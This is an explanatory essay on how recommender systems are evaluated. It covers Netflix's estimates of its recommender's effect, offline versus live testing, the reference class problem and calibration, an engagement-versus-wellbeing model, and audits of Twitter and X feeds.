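$$P(\text{title } j) = \frac{e^{a_j + b_j s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{a_k + b_k s_k}}$$

The term $a_j$ is how well title $j$ suits the viewer, estimated from what they have watched before. The term $s_j$ is 1 if Netflix recommends the title and 0 otherwise, and $b_j$ is the boost the recommendation gives. The 1 in the denominator stands for watching nothing. The full model has separate boosts for different parts of the page.

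Separating $a_j$ from $b_j$ is difficult because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway. The researchers controlled for what the system knew about each viewer and relied on the remaining variation, which they attribute to Netflix's random exploration. They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which they made some categories of title more prominent and others less. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shifts.

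The paper used the model to simulate replacing the current recommendations with simpler ones. Concentration in the table is the sum of all titles' squared shares of viewing, so it rises when fewer titles take more of the audience.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

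Netflix's older claim that at least 75% of its downloads and rentals came from its recommender measures something different from the 16%. A title can count toward the 75% even if the viewer would otherwise have searched for it or watched something else. The 16% is an estimate of how much viewing would disappear if the recommendations were random, and random recommendations also prompt some viewing.

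Zielnicki and colleagues also compared Netflix viewers who were recommended a title with average viewers who weren't, and split the difference in their chances of watching it into three parts. About 51% was due to selection, because the chosen viewers were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% was the effect that showing the title would have on an average viewer, and 42% was the extra effect on the viewers Netflix had picked. A company that credited its recommender with the whole difference would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of about two. The extra effect was largest for moderately popular titles, which appeal to a sizeable group who may not find them on their own.

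Most of the researchers work for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. They present the 4% as evidence against Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues' doubts about modern methods, but those doubts were about weak baselines, and the researchers didn't tune their matrix factorisation. They suspect, though, that their estimates are too low, because people who kept getting poor recommendations would stop trusting them.

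Engagement in this study is the chance that someone watches something on a given day. The researchers expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to viewers, but they decline to make precise claims about welfare because different explanations for the extra viewing would have different implications. The model treats not watching the same way whether the person spent twenty minutes browsing fruitlessly or went to bed early.

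### What an A/B test settles

An A/B test avoids most of these difficulties by assigning users at random, but its result is an average for the users tested, during the weeks of the test, and it holds only if what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. That condition fails if, for example, version B sends viewers to little-known cooks who then post more clips, because group A will enjoy those clips too.

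Measures can also conflict. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a test on a video platform with over 100 million daily users, where the new version slightly raised likes and comments but slightly lowered watch time and shares. Randomisation doesn't settle whether the company should adopt the new version.

Behaviour alone also doesn't explain why a measure changed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test among tens of millions of members of a streaming service, some of whom saw short explanations of their recommendations. Sessions in which people played something rose by 0.3%. The company's researchers took this as a sign that the explanations made browsing easier. That is plausible, but the explanations might also have persuaded people to settle for something sooner.

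A measure can also fail to change when it should. *SAGE* (2026) reports an incident at a job-search service in which a measure of bad results rose 40% in a week, while the ratio of dismissals to applications, the company's closest behavioural sign of relevance, stayed roughly flat. If the same fault had appeared in only one arm of an A/B test, a company watching only that ratio might well have missed it. Tests that last a few weeks also can't show lasting changes in people's tastes.

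### Do offline tests predict live results?

Live tests are slow and need many people. If visitors find something to watch half the time, a company needs about 1.7 million visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50.15%. Companies therefore tend to use offline tests to decide which versions to test live, as *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes. Most academics can't run live tests, and Hidasi and Czapp write in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) that outsiders can't verify the ones companies report.

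An older review, *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), found that in most of the published comparisons it covered, the most accurate model offline was not the most successful one online. Reports from Amazon are mixed. *How Well Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models* examined 36 metrics and found that they agreed with live tests about which of two models was better up to 97% of the time, but *SAER* warns that NDCG often fails to track what customers prefer. The results may differ because the 97% comes from product search, where shoppers have typed what they want, while *SAER* is about recommendations.

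Whether offline and live results agree also depends on which live result the company cares about. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) divided visitors to the German online shop OTTO into five groups and gave each a different setting of one model, ranging from better at predicting clicks to better at predicting orders. Over two weeks and 26.5 million impressions, a 1% gain in offline recall was associated with 0.9% more clicks per impression but 0.2% fewer orders per click. Because all five groups used the same model, the result may not apply to comparisons between different algorithms.

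An offline test can correctly predict that a change will improve recommendations but overstate by how much. *PAIR* (2026) reports that a change to how LinkedIn finds candidates for people recommendations brought a large improvement offline but a smaller one in the live test, because a later ranking stage and other product rules also affect what users see. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that better offline scores went with better online performance, but with diminishing returns.

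Propensity weighting helps in some cases. Gilotte and colleagues compared weighted offline estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests at Criteo. Estimates with simply capped weights had a correlation of −0.15 with the live results, indistinguishable from zero, and missed 64% of the real improvements. Their best method, which compensates for the capping separately in each situation, reached a correlation of 0.49 and missed 16%, but only a little over half of the versions it picked as winners won live. Netflix has since reported a closer match on a narrower problem. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) estimates how much each row of titles adds to the home page, and its estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in live results across 11 A/B tests. The presence of one row is presumably easier to evaluate than a choice among billions of lists.

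Offline tests can also be checked against each other. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) evaluated the same models on sparse logs and on data with far more of the users' reactions filled in. The agreement between the two sets of results depended strongly on the dataset and the set-up, so a good match on one platform is weak evidence about another.

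Most of this evidence also has systematic gaps, because a company usually drops a version that does badly offline, and nobody learns how it would have done live. Gilotte and colleagues consider wrongly rejecting a version worse than wrongly passing one, because a bad version that passes wastes a few weeks of testing, while a rejected improvement may be lost for good. A company could estimate how often it rejects improvements by occasionally running live tests of versions that failed offline. These tests would also be a form of exploration, and users would again risk getting worse recommendations.

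## When do data about many people justify a recommendation to one person?

When collaborative filtering predicts that Ruth will abandon a Spanish lesson, its main evidence is that Ivan abandoned it. Epistemologists, who study what knowledge requires, would ask why Ivan's reaction is evidence about Ruth. The two are alike in that both watch cooking clips to the end, but any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. The prediction therefore depends on which similarities and differences are relevant to the Spanish lesson.

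### Two groups, two predictions

Suppose Joan, like Ruth, has said that she wants to learn Spanish, while Ivan has no interest in languages. Ruth's viewing habits resemble those of Ivan, who watched 10% of the lesson, but she shares a stated goal with Joan, who watched 70%.

More data won't necessarily settle this. Suppose 10,000 late-night cooking viewers came across the lesson and 10% finished it. Among 1,000 people who had said they wanted to learn Spanish, 60% finished it. Ruth belongs to both groups, so the figures support opposite predictions about her, even though both are precise.

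Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. A natural response is to look only at people who belong to both groups. If there are 20 of them, the two percentages leave open whether all 20 finished the lesson or none did, so somebody has to count. If 8 finished it, the estimate is 40%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. Each further fact about Ruth, such as her age or tomorrow's job interview, makes the group more like her but also smaller. Eventually the group contains only Ruth, who has never seen the lesson.

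Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which number is *the* probability that Ruth will finish. Hájek dissolves it by treating conditional probability as basic, so Ruth has one probability of finishing given that she watches cooking clips and another given that she wants to learn Spanish, and neither has to be the real one. The epistemological problem, which he concedes remains, is which of these probabilities should guide us. A feed needs an answer because it has to put the lesson either above or below the ramen.

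*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), by contrast, denies that the choice of reference class is a real problem. A method can be calibrated for some groups and not for others, so we can pick one that should be calibrated for the groups we care about. This is a reasonable answer for a company, which makes millions of predictions and can decide which groups it most wants to get right, but it's less help to Ruth, who is interested in one person.

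Data can still narrow the disagreement. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure an individual's probability, but we can measure the average outcome in a large group, and a model that implies a different average must be wrong. Suppose the platform finds 5,000 people who belong to both of Ruth's groups. A model based on viewing predicts that 10% of them will finish the lesson, and a model based on stated aims predicts 60%. If the platform shows the lesson to all of them and 2,000 (40%) finish it, both models are wrong about this group, and engineers can correct them. The corrected models will then agree on the group's average, though Ruth may still differ from it.

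### What a 70% forecast promises

Calibrated forecasts are right on average, but equally well-calibrated systems can differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose 100 people are about to see a clip that 70 of them will like. The table compares three systems, each of which recommends the clip to anyone whose forecast chance of liking it is above 50%.

| Forecast | People who get the clip | Disappointed | People who would have liked it but miss out |
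|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 90% for 60 people, 40% for the other 40 | 60 | 6 | 16 |
| 100% for 70 people, 0% for the other 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

If 54 of the 60 people and 16 of the 40 people in the second row like the clip, all three systems are perfectly calibrated. The first system requires only the overall share of people who like the clip, which is 70%. Its forecasts are accurate for the group as a whole, but they don't distinguish the 70 people who like the clip from the 30 who don't.

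In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) examines what calibration contributes to the fairness of risk scores, such as estimates of whether someone will commit a crime. Many philosophers and computer scientists hold that if scores are calibrated within each of two groups, a given score "means the same thing" for a member of either. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A forecast of 70% might be right on average for women, for men and for late-night viewers, but much too high for people who already speak Spanish. Ruth belongs to other groups besides women, so the forecast's average accuracy for women doesn't tell us what it means for her.

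Calibration within every possible group would solve this, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other predictor, we can group together the people it got wrong, and it will be miscalibrated for that group. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) adds that nobody could verify calibration within every group with finite data.

It would be unfair to blame a platform for failing a group it could not have identified beforehand, such as the people the system got wrong. But it can identify people who say they want to learn Spanish, and it can certainly identify Ruth. Her own past recommendations are also a reference class. If she finishes 70% of the clips the system gave her a 70% chance of finishing, that is better evidence for her than calibration across all users. Even so, 3,000 well-predicted cooking clips could hide a consistent error about ten language lessons.

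### Would the system notice if it were wrong?

A belief can be very probably true without being knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain they have lost, but many philosophers would deny that they *know* it before hearing the result. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) draws on two tests philosophers have proposed for knowledge. Under Robert Nozick's test, usually called sensitivity, a person knows something only if they would stop believing it were it false. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson instead require safety, which means the belief could not easily have been false.

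A system that recommends the most popular clip to everyone fails the test of sensitivity. Suppose 90% of viewers like the clip. If Ruth were one of the other 10%, the system would recommend it to her anyway, because nothing about her affects what it does.

Safety is harder to judge. If Ruth has always loved this kind of clip, the prediction that she will like it could not easily have been false, but the same method could easily have gone wrong for someone else. So whether the prediction counts as safe depends on which situations we compare with Ruth's. We could consider only slightly different situations of her own or also include other people's, so we again have to choose a reference class.

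A personalised prediction can pass the sensitivity test if the person's record would have been different had the prediction been false. If Ruth disliked noodles, she would have skipped the ramen clips, and the next one would have ranked lower. But her record would be the same even if she would love the Spanish lesson, so the system would still predict that she'd abandon it.

Even when a system does have information about a person, it may be right to ignore it. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models recommendation when a platform has only noisy evidence of whether someone belongs to a majority or a minority. In an invented case, 80% of users prefer comedies and 20% prefer documentaries, and the platform's guess about each person is right 75% of the time. When it guesses "documentaries", the chance that the person does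 prefer them is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25} \approx 0.43$$

A comedy is still the better choice, because the platform is right 80% of the time if it shows everyone comedies and 75% of the time if it follows its guesses. Each recommendation is the best one the evidence supports, yet everyone who prefers documentaries gets the wrong film.

Sensitivity may be too much to ask of a recommendation. A friend who says "everyone loved this" gives Ruth useful information without knowing that she'll love it, and a 90% chance of being right is enough to recommend a free two-minute clip. How far people's tastes agree matters more. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested this in an online experiment where consumers could see one another's ratings. When consumers shared the same tastes, ratings raised their earnings by matching them with better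 products. When tastes differed, combined ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money toward whichever type of consumer the early ratings favoured.

### Friends, strangers and jokes

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who know someone, as Ruth's friends know her, make better recommendations than a system that uses a table of strangers' reactions. The test used jokes, where a shared sense of humour should give friends an advantage.

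Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments before publication, in a column carried by Valley News (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors to a museum in Chicago, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated the same 12 jokes without seeing their partner. The partners then swapped computers, and each saw four of their partner's ratings, chosen at random, and predicted the remaining eight. The recommender predicted ratings from a person's ratings of four jokes, using patterns in the ratings of 454 people, including the participants.

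People predicted their partners' ratings fairly well, but the recommender did better, as it did in further contests with thousands of people. Yeomans and colleagues found that it beat strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand.

This is good evidence that data about strangers can support better predictions about someone than personal acquaintance does. It doesn't show that the recommender had better information about each person, because some of its lead may have come from better information about the jokes. Ratings from 454 people gave it an excellent estimate of which jokes most people find funny, while a partner had mainly their own reaction to go on.

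People with unusual tastes can help separate the two, because the average is a poor guide for them. *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) cites a 2008 experiment in which even strangers could outperform a recommender for atypical users. Like the recommender, the strangers didn't know these users personally, so they presumably noticed something in the users' choices that the recommender missed.

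Bourgin and colleagues compared people and programs on a different task. They showed 47 people between one and five songs from a hidden playlist and asked which of 21 others belonged to it. Seven did, seven were from the same genre and seven were from other genres. Another 40 people did the same with reading lists. In some cases, psychological models of how people generalise from examples captured patterns in these choices that standard collaborative filtering missed. This shows a difference in how people and recommenders generalise from examples, but a model can match people's choices without correctly predicting what someone will enjoy.

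### Grading advice that nobody can check

The joke experiments had a right answer because each person had already rated the jokes. Much of the advice people now ask language models for has no such answer to check against. Vardi and Sedoc propose judging this advice by its "epistemic warrant", the range of circumstances in which a recommendation remains supported. One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, with engineering students as a narrower case and high-school students as a related one.

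| Grade of warrant | Where the recommendation is supported |
|---|---|
| None | Not even in the situation described |
| Conditional | In that situation, but not in every reasonable narrower version of it |
| Basic | In every reasonable narrower version, but not in every reasonable broader or related one |
| Strong | In all of them |

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with four tiers of tests. In the first, they ask the model the same question ten more times. In the second, they reword the question without changing the decision, for example by swapping the options or asking which is worse. In the third, they ask about eight narrower cases, and in the fourth, about eight broader or related ones. The model fails a tier if it reverses its answer even once. Failing either of the first two means no warrant, failing the third means conditional warrant, and failing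 only the fourth means basic warrant.

Seven models answered 100 questions of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol received no warrant on 25 of them, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B received none on 81. A model's reported confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer would pass the tests. Two models reported 100% confidence on whether a musician should prefer selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its answer passed every test.

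Warrant cannot be observed, so Vardi and Sedoc tested the construct validity of their grades, meaning whether the grades behaved as a measure of warrant should. In 23 of 24 sampled pairs, most of a panel of 18 people agreed with the intended relation between the original question and its variant. Vardi and Sedoc also tested six models on 40 more questions whose grades they and outside experts had fixed in advance. For five of the models, the assigned grades rose significantly in the expected order. Exact matches ranged from 30% to 60%. Finally, 63 people answered the original 100 questions, with about 21 answers per question. They agreed more on questions where the models' answers had stronger warrant, with significant correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the seven models.

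These results support using the grades as a rough guide to how widely a piece of advice applies. But human agreement is an imperfect way to check the grades. Both Claude models received strong warrant for their answers on whether an electric car or a train uses energy more efficiently per person, while people were almost evenly split, perhaps only because many of them didn't know.

A stable answer can also be wrong every time. A program with one fixed ranking of products would never reverse itself, so it would receive strong warrant for every answer. Safety requires an answer to stay *true* in nearby circumstances, but the tests check only whether it stays the same. Under the sensitivity test, a false answer ought to change. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge the problem of "stubborn" models and suggest checking for models that give uniformly high grades to very different decisions. They also have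 some reassuring evidence from the 30 questions, out of 40 with preset grades, for which experts had named the better option. Every model answer to these 30 that received any warrant agreed with the experts.

This doesn't protect someone whose circumstances are unusual. Suppose a model consistently recommends Spanish over Russian, but Ruth's sister has married into a Russian-speaking family in Kazakhstan. The advice could hold in all eight narrower cases and still be wrong for Ruth, because none of them includes a sister there. Vardi and Sedoc note that missing cases can only make warrant look stronger than it is, and suggest letting people add their own. That would help Ruth if she thought to mention her sister.

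These tests all involve a choice between two options. A feed ranks thousands of items using someone's history, without a written situation that a tester could narrow or broaden. Engineers could apply the same general idea by deleting part of Ruth's history and checking whether the same clips stay at the top. If the top clips stay the same, the ranking doesn't depend on a few stray clips in her history, but it could still be based on a wrong interpretation of the rest.

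### What the clips meant to her

Suppose Ruth watched hundreds of ramen clips while caring for her father, who was fond of one of the cooks. Her father has since died. Her log indicates a strong and lasting interest in ramen, and it most resembles the logs of ramen enthusiasts.

Greene and Shmueli (2020) argue in *Beyond Our Behavior* that the meaning of logged behaviour is ambiguous, because the same act can come from many different states of mind. Regular patterns in a log may also reflect what the platform makes easy more than what the person prefers. Kleinberg et al. (2023) make a related point about what they call inversion problems, where the real goal depends on a mental state that behavioural data don't measure directly. Two of them, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the joke experiments, so their point doesn't come from doubt that algorithms can predict.

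Greene and Shmueli want recommenders to aim for "narrative accuracy", which they define as the subjective fit between a person's story about themselves and a system's data and recommendations. Ruth's profile would fail on both counts. They connect such failures with epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. Ruth knows why she watched the clips, but the system has no way to record her reason. On this view, it treats her unfairly even if it correctly predicts that she'll watch the next one. Greene and Shmueli propose giving people a say in how platforms interpret the events they record.

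The obvious reply is that people misunderstand themselves. Greene and Shmueli cite some evidence for this, from research on movements that people begin without any sense of conscious control, and they think we overestimate how freely we act. They conclude that software might learn to detect such behaviour and give it less weight than deliberate choices. But if people often don't notice what causes their behaviour, their explanations of it are suspect too. Ruth might sincerely say that she watches ramen clips to learn the technique, although she has never made ramen. How reliably people answer when a platform asks them is a separate question, but we shouldn't assume that their explanation is right whenever it conflicts with the log of what they did.

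Her account can be useful even if it might be wrong, because it helps in choosing the reference class. If the platform had information about her father, it could compare her with people who had watched for someone else's sake, and it might predict that her interest would fade. If she still finishes every ramen clip a year later, there would be some reason to doubt her explanation, though she might also be watching because she misses him.

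## When does engagement fail to show what a person wants?

People often watch more than they mean to. Ruth might open her feed at midnight for a few clips, put her phone down an hour later and wish she had stopped after ten minutes. Her log would look the same as on a night when she wanted the whole hour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan analyse this problem with a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*.

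One model of this problem starts with an analogy to a party. A guest empties a bowl of crisps, the host refills it, and the guest empties it again. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who keeps refilling a bowl of salad is less likely to misread the guest. The platform in the model, like a well-meaning host, aims only to make its users better off but can observe only what they do. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading their behaviour.

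### Two selves in one session

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. As Ruth watches a series of clips, four quantities determine how long she stays and how much good it does her:

- $v$ is the average value of a clip to her reflective self.
- $W$ is what she would get from spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.
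- $q$ is the content's span, the probability after each clip that her reflective self still wants another. Once she has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to her.
- $p$ is the content's "moreishness", the probability that a clip appeals to her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without making a decision.

While Ruth still wants clips, each one gives her a net benefit of $v - W$, and this part of the session lasts $1/(1-q)$ clips on average. When she has had enough, she leaves as soon as a clip fails to hold her. Until then she watches another $p/(1-p)$ clips on average, and each costs her $W$. Her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

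$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Ruth's reflective self can foresee all this. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose watching a clip is worth 3 to Ruth and sleeping for the same time is worth 1. The table shows her average session with the platform's original selection and with three alternatives.

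| Selection | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Clips she wants | Clips she watches | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| More compulsive clips | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Clips that interest her for longer | 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| Long-winded tutorials | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

All three alternatives lengthen the average session from 6 clips to 9, so they would score equally in an A/B test that measured session length. But Ruth is better off only with the clips that hold her interest for longer. The compulsive clips keep her watching after she has had enough, and she keeps watching the tutorials because she still hasn't got what she came for. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, someone who wants to know how to pair earphones with a phone would be best served by a single clear video.

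In this model, engagement can provably go wrong in only two ways. If the content that produces the longest sessions isn't the best for the user, either it is more moreish than the best content or its clips are less valuable. If it is no more moreish, its sessions can be longer only because its span is greater. With a greater span and clips at least as valuable, it would leave the user better off than the best content, which is impossible, so its clips must be less valuable.

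If the platform keeps making its clips more compulsive, Ruth's sessions get longer until moreishness reaches about 0.91. At that point she watches 15 clips, 10 more than she wants, and her net benefit is zero. Any further increase makes her stop opening the app. An engineer who looked only at session lengths would see steady improvement and then, with no warning, the loss of a very engaged user.

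Moreishness isn't always bad, because whatever makes a clip hard to stop watching may also make it good. Suppose a clip's value is $3 + 0.8p$, so that it rises slightly with its moreishness, $p$. Ruth is then best off when $p$ is 0.5, where her benefit is 11, compared with 10 when $p$ is 0. But session length keeps rising well past that point and peaks at nearly 19 clips, where her benefit is zero.

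Offering people more choice can have a similar effect. Some apps ask people to pick the next video from several previews, any of which might tempt their impulsive self. If each of five previews has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one tempts them is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. A platform that chose the number of previews to maximize engagement would tend to offer more than is best for its users, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it would offer fewer.

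### What a platform can and can't infer

A clip's value doesn't appear in the formula for session length, and affects engagement only by determining whether Ruth opens the app. Span and moreishness both appear in the formula, but their effects are so similar that a platform can't tell them apart. If we swap them in the original selection, so that the span is 0.5 and the moreishness 0.8, Ruth wants 2 clips and still watches 6 on average. Her benefit falls from 9 to 0. In the model, her session lengths have the same distribution before and after the swap, so even a perfect record of millions of sessions wouldn't show which kind of content she was watching.

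Other behaviour can help show when engagement is misleading. When content is compulsive but not very rewarding, people with better alternatives stay away, so long sessions combined with a shrinking number of visitors are a warning sign. A platform can also ask people how much of their time on it they regret, but it shouldn't simply try to minimise regret, because people who never use the platform have no time on it to regret.

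The platform can also interrupt people. Suppose it replaces one clip in ten with a suggestion to take a break, which has no value and no pull but doesn't satisfy Ruth's interest either. Kleinberg and colleagues model mixed content by averaging the parameters of its ingredients. By that rule, Ruth would watch about 7.3 of the more compulsive clips in a session instead of 9, and be slightly better off. With the clips that interest her for longer, she would watch about 8.7 instead of 9, and be slightly worse off. The breaks would distinguish two selections with the same average session length. Autoplay could be a test in the opposite direction. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

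These inferences depend on assumptions about how a break or autoplay affects people, which can't be learned from the log. The model also simplifies a good deal by treating every clip Ruth watches after she has had enough as worth nothing to her, though she might enjoy some of them. It shows that longer sessions can leave people worse off, but not how often they do in real feeds.

### What Twitter chose and what its users said

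*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected for people with what those people said they wanted. The data are from February 2023, before Twitter became X, so the study covers an older system than the one whose code X released in 2026.

The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its politics, the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see tweets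 like it on Twitter.

The comparison with a chronological feed is useful because people choose whom to follow. If the algorithm's selection is angrier than the latest posts from those accounts, the users' choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference. An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives these percentages for political tweets:

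| Political tweets that | Algorithm | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility toward the other political side | 46% | 38% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Came from the opposing side | 16% | 11% |

After reading tweets chosen by the algorithm, people felt worse about their political opponents than after reading the chronological tweets. They felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

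Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so the extra time came with hardly any increase in how much people said they valued the tweets. For political tweets, participants preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations.

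This last result doesn't have to mean that people dislike anger. The algorithm's political tweets were angrier, but they also came more often from participants' political opponents, and some participants may have objected mainly to that.

A further analysis gives some support to that suspicion. The researchers took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Most of the hostility that disappeared was aimed at the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want might therefore make their feeds more pleasant while showing them less from people who disagree with them.

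Changing how ties are broken may be a fairly easy remedy. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead ranked hostile tweets below others with the same score, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. However, these feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had chosen. With more tweets to choose from, people might have picked more civil tweets from their opponents.

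The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and it captured their feeds at particular moments. Milli and colleagues add in their 2023 preprint that answering questions about twenty tweets may have tired participants, and that the algorithm influences whom users follow. The chronological feed therefore doesn't reflect only users' own choices.

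### People's values and their replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined whether X's feed favours posts that express the values its users say they hold. Their main sample was a nationally representative group of 715 Americans who actively use X. In September and October 2024, they measured how much each participant cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. They then used a language model trained on human judgements to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in that person's "For You" feed.

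They compared these results using a correlation between rankings, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's stated values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But the correlation between their stated values and the values the algorithm favoured when choosing among those posts was −0.150. The next table gives the results by party.

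| People's stated values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a replication, the figure for the algorithm was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the evidence of misalignment is much stronger for Democrats. In the main study, members of both parties overestimated how well the algorithm aligned with their values.

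A negative correlation here means that the algorithm tends to favor posts that fit people's values less. The feed can still mostly express those values, because the posts come from accounts that tend to share them. People can also care about something without wanting to read about it. Someone who cares deeply about nature may prefer not to see pictures of burning forests.

Epstein and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm learning from replies in which people argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study's data, but in Twitter's 2023 code, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would have made up about two thirds of the weighted total if all the other recorded actions had been likes.

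The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 engagements by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies depends on about 65 replies. The study is also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say that the proposed mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the study's findings when it says that people engage more with content they disagree with. People's likes and reposts agreed with their values, and only Democrats' replies conflicted with their values on average.

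Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, has given some support to the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to enrage them. He said X had since multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X appears to have checked that figure. If it is right, X improved its feed by treating a reply to a friend and a reply to a stranger as different kinds of evidence, even though a log records both as the same action.

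### Actual and ideal preferences

People sometimes notice a similar gap in their own news feeds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young adults who use social media. They valued balanced perspectives, trustworthy sources and informative content in a feed, but also entertainment.

Some participants suspected that platforms had a financial reason to favour engaging posts. Others pointed out that highly opinionated people react more often and more strongly, so a feed can put divisive posts at the top even if its user doesn't want them. This could happen to Ruth even if she had no trouble with self-control, because a system that predicts her behaviour partly from other people's could show her the posts that the most opinionated of them react to.

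*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommending what people actually want with recommending what they would ideally want. Its example is a reader who is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed political reporting. The results suggest that she would be more likely to choose the opinion piece if an algorithm recommended it, and would enjoy it more. But she would feel that her time was less well spent, and would be less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

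A reader can enjoy a sensational article and still think less of the service that suggested it. This complicates the usual contrast between wanting and liking, in which someone might want a crisp but eat it without pleasure. An algorithm that learned from either the reader's clicks or her reported enjoyment would recommend more such articles.

### The case for engagement

Platforms still have good reasons to use engagement. The most practical is that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. If Ruth answers one question for every thousand clips she sees, her answers alone won't support many predictions about particular clips.

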